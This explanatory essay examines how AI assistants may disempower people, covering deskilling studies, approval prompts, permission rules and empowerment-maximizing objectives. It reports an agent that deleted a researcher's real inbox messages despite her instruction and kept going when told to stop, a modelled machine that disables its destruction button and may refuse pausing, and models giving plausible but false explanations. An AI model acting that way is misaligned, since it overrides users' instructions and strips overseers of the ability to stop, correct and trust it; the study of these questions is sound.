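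Some philosophers think more of Hegel's story applies to technology. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* argues that a technological object can take the place of the other person in the story, and cites soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. But Hegel's lord wanted recognition in return, and the soldiers got none from their robots. Juchniewicz (2024) accepts this limit and develops a model in which recognition between people and technology goes only one way.

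In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argued that we may well remain the masters of robots, but "vulnerable, alienated, and automated" ones. In his view, we become vulnerable because we depend on the machines, and alienated because they deal with the world for us. He argued that people who fear enslavement by robots are therefore worried about the wrong outcome.

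How much ability people lose depends on what the machine leaves them to do. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot is still largely doing the operation. Coeckelbergh counts an activity as work only if it mixes one's labour with nature. Someone who repairs an automatic system is working in this sense, and gains know-how, but someone who only supervises it isn't. By this standard, approving the week's groceries on a phone doesn't count as work, even though it keeps the machine's owner in control.

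Coeckelbergh also doubted his own argument, questioning whether people should think about technology in terms of masters and slaves at all. He found those terms more useful for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job.

Danaher argued more broadly, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2017), that robots and AI will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents, and so reduce them to moral patients. A moral agent takes responsibility for what she does, while a moral patient has interests that matter but "does not take ownership over the moral content of its own existence", in a definition of Danaher's quoted in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*. A baby is a patient and not yet an agent, while most adults are both. Danaher expects adults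 to act like agents less often, not to stop being agents altogether. He thinks this would still be a crisis, because liberal democracies rely on people who can take responsibility and want to.

### Skill, confidence and willingness

A person can be able to act but unwilling to. Suppose three neighbours have each used a grocery assistant for five years, and it breaks down for a week. Anna tries to plan the meals but buys too much fish and forgets the milk. Beth plans them well but is sure she has made a mistake, and rings her sister twice to check. Carol knows she could plan them, but she orders pizza every night until the assistant is working again.

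Anna has lost skill, Beth has lost confidence and Carol has lost the willingness to decide. While the assistant works, nobody could tell from their shopping who had lost what. One loss can lead to another, since Carol gets no practice and may be as unskilled as Anna in a few years. But detecting each loss takes different evidence, because a performance test would reveal Anna's and miss the other two.

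### Doctors without their AI

The most striking evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by pointing out suspicious spots. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI once they had begun to use it regularly.

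According to The ASCO Post, four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021, and their doctors then did colonoscopies with or without it at random. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

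Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, although its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, as HMP Global Learning Network reports. Differences in the patients' age and sex didn't explain it either. But the researchers compared two periods at the same centres, with no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI. The rate could have fallen anyway if the later patients were healthier in some unmeasured way, or if the doctors were busier that winter.

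It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. A few months is a short time to forget what they had learned from 2,000 procedures. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). The doctors may have recognised adenomas as well as ever but searched less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing them out. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but careless searching is probably easier to correct than a forgotten skill.

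### People who ask what to say

A detection rate can't show whether people are losing the confidence or the willingness to run their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such a loss in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models classified and summarised the conversations so the researchers could study them without reading private messages.

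The researchers rated each conversation's potential, from none to severe, for three kinds of harm. A user might come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for her, or let it take actions that ought to express her own values. The most common severe rating was for false beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

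In one cluster of conversations, people repeatedly asked the AI what to write to someone they were romantically interested in. It gave them complete messages, with emojis and instructions like waiting three or four hours before replying. They seemed to send these almost word for word, then came back for the next one. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Like the owner whose assistant writes to a grieving friend, they had lost authorship even though they had approved every word.

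More rarely, people called the AI "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. If they did as it told them, it was their master in the sense of command, although it couldn't force them to obey or to keep talking to it. Some may have been playing a game, and Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them.

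A single conversation can't show that someone has lost the ability to act for themselves, because it doesn't show what they were like before. Someone who tells an AI that it knows better sounds short of confidence, and someone who only wants the script sounds unwilling to decide, but either may always have been that way. A man might ask for a script after a first date because he has never known what to write. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

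The researchers found signs that someone had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They think the true number is probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over decisions they would later wish they had made themselves. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could instead reflect a lasting human desire to defer, as Sunstein's defence of choosing not to choose would predict. These potentially harmful conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who sent in ratings may have changed.

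### Tutors that teach and tutors that answer

AI can also build skills. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils at 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 maths classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Of Gemini's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and only 2% gave the solution outright.

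Pupils in these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a final test than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Google was testing its own product, though it hired another organisation to write and run the tests.

In a trial at the University of Maryland, access to an AI study assistant seemed to make students do worse. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer the assistant to their students in the autumn of 2025. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. They also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. About 74% of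 requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

The Maryland assistant is weak evidence that a tutor that asks questions helps people learn and one that gives answers harms them. It had a mode that guided students towards an answer, which only two instructors had switched on at the end of term. But only about 15% of students tried the assistant in either mode, and 40% of those had just one session.

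If the assistant lowered only its users' grades, each user's grade must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student into the bottom 1%. Bartanen (2026) concludes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that one could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason. With so few instructors, a handful of strict markers could account for much of the difference. The university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

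A larger trial supports the more hopeful result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and maths classes, whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The tools improved learning, as measured by assessments that students completed without AI, such as supervised exams on paper.

So using AI doesn't inevitably make people less capable. But in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, teachers had decided to use the AI for learning. A household assistant is meant to get tasks like grocery shopping done, whether or not its owner can still do them.

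### What tools have always done

Even if she forgets how to shop, she may have little reason to mind. Looms now weave cloth almost by themselves, as Aristotle imagined, and few people are sorry that they can't weave. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about people who navigate by GPS and can no longer find their way by the stars. They think that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them.

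Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more radical version of this reply in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. If they are right, someone who relies on a good enough tool may not have lost an ability, because part of that ability is now in the tool.

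Otto's notebook met three conditions. He always had it with him, could consult it easily and trusted it without checking. Clark and Chalmers tentatively added a fourth, that he had accepted each entry in the past. A grocery assistant could meet the first three but perhaps not the fourth. Otto wrote down the address because he believed it, but an assistant may have inferred that its owner prefers oat milk when she has never thought about it.

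Nobody else can rewrite Otto's notebook overnight, either. If an assistant became part of its owner's mind, a company that could update it without asking her could alter her memory as well as what she buys. So although the extended mind thesis makes relying on an assistant look healthier, it makes the company's power over the assistant look worse.

The comparison with tools is convincing for weaving and for most shopping. It is weaker for the skills a person needs to tell whether her assistant is serving her well. Someone who no longer knows what coffee costs can't notice that she is paying too much for it. If she has stopped asking herself what she wants, she also can't notice when the assistant gets it wrong. Doctors who use AI to find adenomas need that same skill to catch its mistakes.

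### When everyone delegates

People can give up weaving because they can buy cloth, and most can buy cloth because somebody pays them for other work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that AI could weaken nearly everyone's position in this exchange, even if no machine turns hostile.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Employers need workers, who can leave or strike, and governments need taxpayers. As AI gets better at more kinds of work, each organisation has a reason to use it in place of people, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors. As people become less necessary, they have less influence over what these institutions do. This requires no single breakthrough, and every step may look like an improvement to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues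 think this could end in an existential catastrophe, because people might permanently lose the power to steer their own societies.

When many people each make a reasonable choice to save time by delegating a task, they can leave others needing to delegate it too. Suppose a neighbourhood has 2,000 households, and its grocer can stay open only if at least 300 of them shop there in person. Once more than 1,700 have handed their shopping to assistants that order from a warehouse, the grocer closes, although no household chose that outcome. The households that never wanted an assistant now need one too.

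This differs from the helplessness in Forster's story, because people could keep every skill they have and still lose influence. Most people are more like Hegel's bondsman than his lord, in that others depend on their work. If machines take the bondsman's place, only the people who own or control the machines become lords.

Sharma and colleagues connect this with their own findings. They expect teams of humans and AIs to compete with people before AI agents working alone do. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members leave value judgements to the AI, much of the economy and culture could drift away from what people care about, even while humans nominally still do the work.

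The main objection is that people would probably interrupt the process. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people who lose their jobs or their say in public life tend to notice, and they can strike, boycott companies or vote for restrictions. They would also have longer to react to a gradual decline than to a sudden takeover, and they would have the most power to react at the start.

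Kulveit and colleagues can answer that people may lose economic, political and cultural influence together, and so can't easily use one kind to win back another. A country that restricts AI may also fear falling behind one that doesn't. These are good reasons to think resistance could fail, but they don't show that it would. A lot depends on whether people act while others still need them. In the example, 300 households could keep the grocer open by agreeing to shop there, but they would have to agree before it closed.

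## What would keep the person in charge?

A household can't keep a grocer open by itself, but it can decide how much its own assistant does. Designers have proposed several ways to keep people in charge, and these protect against different kinds of mastery. For example, an approval prompt can stop an assistant from spending money against its owner's wishes, but it doesn't help an owner who has forgotten how to shop.

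### Approval before the act

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one of OpenAI's agents, called dots, notices that its user is working through dinner. It checks the calendar and suggests two delivery meals with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. OpenAI's Wallet makes it hard for the dot to skip this approval, because the dot never sees the real card details and can't supply the fingerprint or face scan itself.

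Requiring people's approval protects them from being commanded, because if a person and the dot disagree about dinner, the person's "no" settles it. It protects them less from having their goals controlled, since the dot chose which two meals to suggest. It also works only if people think about what they are approving.

People often approve a computer's actions without understanding them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few people read or understood the permission screens that appear when they install software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on a mode that approves everything, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a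 session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested approval prompts with 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went too far, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages. One group had to approve or refuse every action. They spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of those that went too far. For a second group, a language model handled the safest actions and left ten for the participants to decide, including all seven that went too far. This group approved 46% of the seven, so having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter.

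Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The study counted an action as going too far if the task didn't call for it, and some participants may have liked the idea of travel insurance, especially since the money was imaginary. Participants also distinguished between actions. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 35% let the assistant read private messages.

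A record of approvals is hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. An assistant that asks less often after its owner has said yes fifty times might be treating her tiredness as consent.

Better prompts would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a prompt without context leaves people guessing, and that some products ask them to approve a whole plan instead of each step. A plan for four dinners and £70 of groceries is easier to judge than thirty separate requests. But sometimes a request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose the assistant asks permission to tell a courier that nobody will be home until Sunday. This looks harmless unless the owner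 remembers that on Tuesday she let it give the same courier the front door code.

### Initiative by type of task

People can avoid some of these prompts by deciding in advance. Keverenge reports that users of dots can write Custom Rules that require approval for particular actions or block them. OpenAI also limits dots to read-only tools when they do background research unasked, and it always leaves jobs such as changing a password to the user. With settings like these, an owner could let her assistant buy coffee freely, make it ask before buying books and forbid it to answer condolence letters. She would make these decisions once, when she had time to think about them.

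A third group in the permission study wrote such rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They let through 60% of the actions that went too far, more than the people who had to approve everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

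It is unclear why they approved so much. People who would have refused to share private messages may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt, leaving a more permissive group to answer it. But that can't explain much of the difference for money, because almost everyone chose "ask" for that category. Of those people, 61% approved an airport lounge pass, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action individually. The researchers also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. People in all three groups reported having a lot of control.

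The rules that did settle whether an action was allowed worked as intended. "Never" rules blocked 31 of the actions that went too far, and no one had to be asked. A household would probably do better with a firm spending limit than with "ask me before spending money".

A firm rule still needs something to enforce it. The same study describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text, and nothing prevented the model from acting against it. A separate program can block forbidden actions, but it has to recognise them. In one test, a language model sorted 120 software tools by what they could do. Its mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. The researchers had deliberately included ambiguous tools,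 so the rate might be lower in ordinary use. Wallet's fingerprint check avoids this problem for any payment that has to go through it.

Companies may not give users much choice over how their agents are supervised. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to constant requests for permission was automatic review by another model, which users had little or no control over.

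### Records that a user can act on

A user can also check what an assistant has done and object. Ortiz reports that dots now have an activity view, where people can monitor, stop or redirect background work. Since few people will read a complete log, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing the important actions, any unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used.

To contest an action, a user needs to know why the assistant took it. If the assistant buys a worse coffee because the roaster pays the assistant's supplier, a receipt for "Coffee, £10" doesn't include that reason. A better record would list the coffee the assistant rejected, the instruction it relied on and the roaster's payment. It would also show what the user approved alongside what the assistant did, since these can differ. The assistant's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible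 reason that had nothing to do with the purchase.

Most owners won't read even a good record, but it can still protect them if somebody else reads it. A consumer group that compared records from a thousand households could notice a bias towards one roaster that no single customer would. Somebody must also be able to act on such a finding. OpenAI says that purchases through Wallet keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, so a buyer may be able to take a complaint to someone other than the company that runs her assistant. That gives her some protection against domination, though it won't help with a message the assistant shouldn't have sent.

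### Counting what a person can do

Approvals, rules and records restrain an assistant that acts on its estimate of what someone wants. Some researchers have instead tried making the assistant aim to increase what a person is able to do, whatever her goals are. They measure this as empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world. If knowing her actions doesn't help us predict what happens next, she has no influence over it.

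Suppose the assistant is arranging a train journey for Friday, and count only the seats in which its owner could travel. If it books one non-refundable ticket, she will travel in that seat whatever she does. If it holds four refundable seats at different times, she can choose any of the four. It takes two yes-or-no answers to pick out one seat in four, so her choice carries 2 bits of information, compared with 0 for the single ticket. In general, with A for her actions and S for the later state:

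Empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H measures uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose. If she is equally likely to pick any of the four seats, H(S) is 2. Once we know her choice, no uncertainty is left, so H(S | A) is 0.

A variant called effective empowerment is calculated from the choices she actually makes. If she takes the nine o'clock train 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, her effective empowerment is about 1.36 bits. If she always takes the nine o'clock, it is zero, because options she never uses don't count.

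*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared two assistants for a simulated person trapped in the middle of a grid by four blocks too heavy for the person to move. Both assistants could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. One tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, while the other simply increased the person's empowerment.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
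|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that guessed sometimes put a block on the spot the person wanted to reach. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues, so both were stuck. The assistants that increased the person's empowerment always succeeded but took longer. An assistant that knows which milk its owner wants should therefore just buy it, but one that is unsure might do better to keep her options open.

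*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) developed a version of the method for larger problems. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. They took finished programs, cut them off at random points, and had a language model judge how predictable the next stretch was. They trained the assistant to suggest text for as long as it remained predictable, then stop. The programmer would type less of the routine code and write the parts that required a decision.

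Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the trained one. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person versus 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the untrained version. The study was small and used two competition-style problems, so it is weak evidence about ordinary programming and even weaker evidence about grocery shopping.

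Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could use the same method to take predictable actions automatically. That would suit a regular coffee order, but a predictable decision can still be important. If a model could predict nearly every word of its owner's letter to a grieving friend, the method would have it write the letter for her. It would leave her to choose between two jams she likes equally, because that choice is hard to predict. The method measures how unpredictable her next action is, which is only an upper limit on how much that action affects the future.

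### When more options are worse

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure of power that accounts for reliability. They estimate a person's chance of achieving each goal she might have. With their preferred setting, and ignoring delays, they then square these chances, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2. Four certain seats still give her 2 bits. If each train has a 50% chance of being cancelled, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as one certain seat.

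Long menus can also reduce her power, because people make mistakes. Suppose a shopper is nine times as likely to pick the coffee she wants as any particular other coffee on the list. Their formula then gives:

| Coffees offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% if it is the one offered | 0 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 |
| 40 | 19% | 0.49 |

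An assistant using this measure would offer her eight coffees rather than four. But if the coffee she wants is among the four, she is more likely to pick it from the shorter list, and she might reasonably prefer that.

People also want to be rid of some options. If an assistant only tried to maximize the options a person has now, it would let the man who asked to be kept out of betting sites back in. One that looked further ahead might keep him out, since gambling away his rent would leave him with fewer options next month. But it would be acting on its own forecast rather than on his request.

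The measure has some attractive consequences. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if a person gives a wrong answer 10% of the time and there is a small penalty for delay, the machine should ask her to confirm an order once before carrying it out. It would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to her orders, so that she can plan better.

Its response to being switched off is more worrying. In the paper's model, the machine usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing its help for good would permanently reduce what she can do. It may even refuse to be paused if she relies on it heavily. So an owner who could no longer shop for herself would find it hardest to get rid of her assistant, and her dependence would have let it dominate her, though its only aim was to give her more power. The paper suggests making the machine plan as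 if it might one day start acting at random, which would give it a reason to reduce her dependence. These results have been worked out only for simple models and haven't yet been tested on people.

### Other people's options

Holding four refundable seats for one traveller also takes three away from everyone else. If every assistant did this, 25 travellers would sell out a 100-seat train.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) studied this effect on 400 small simulated grids, each with a user, an assistant and a bystander. An assistant that increased its user's influence over events left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant would have in 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence in 49% to 96% of the grids. The rate was highest when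 this assistant could freeze the bystander for three turns, possibly because it treated the bystander's movements as interference.

Empowering the user therefore harmed bystanders less than guessing her goal did, but it still often harmed them. The researchers also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 grids where the bystander had lost out, but the user achieved less.

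Somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to whoever has the fewest options. Suppose eight people each have one choice between two things. At one setting of their formula, no gain to seven of them can make up for leaving the eighth with no choice. A company that sells an assistant to the traveller has little commercial reason to adopt this rule for the benefit of strangers on the platform.

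### What no setting can change

Companies also publish general rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A company can use these rules to instruct a model to respect people's decisions and avoid encouraging reliance they wouldn't want. That could help with dependence, which approval prompts don't address, but the company still has to train the model to follow the rules, and training it to please users may work against this. Sharma and colleagues, who raised that problem, propose standard tests to compare how much different models weaken users' control over their own lives. They also propose assistants that check in with users from time to time about how they use the assistant. Customers can compare a model's behaviour with the published rules, but the company can change those rules.

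The supplier can change any setting. In September, OpenAI kept dots off by default for large organisations, so an administrator had to turn them on. Ortiz reports that from 13 January they will be on by default. Many organisations may welcome this, but OpenAI made the decision. A supplier can also change when an assistant asks for approval, which actions a rule covers, what the activity view shows and what counts as an option. Other companies also affect what an owner's settings can achieve, since Steele notes that some retailers ban agents altogether.

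An interface can't bind the company that controls it, so its users need some protection from outside the company. The law can provide part of that protection, and so can a bank that handles disputes or a rival that accepts a user's records. A user is also safer if she can still manage without the assistant, which she could check by switching it off for a week and doing the shopping herself.
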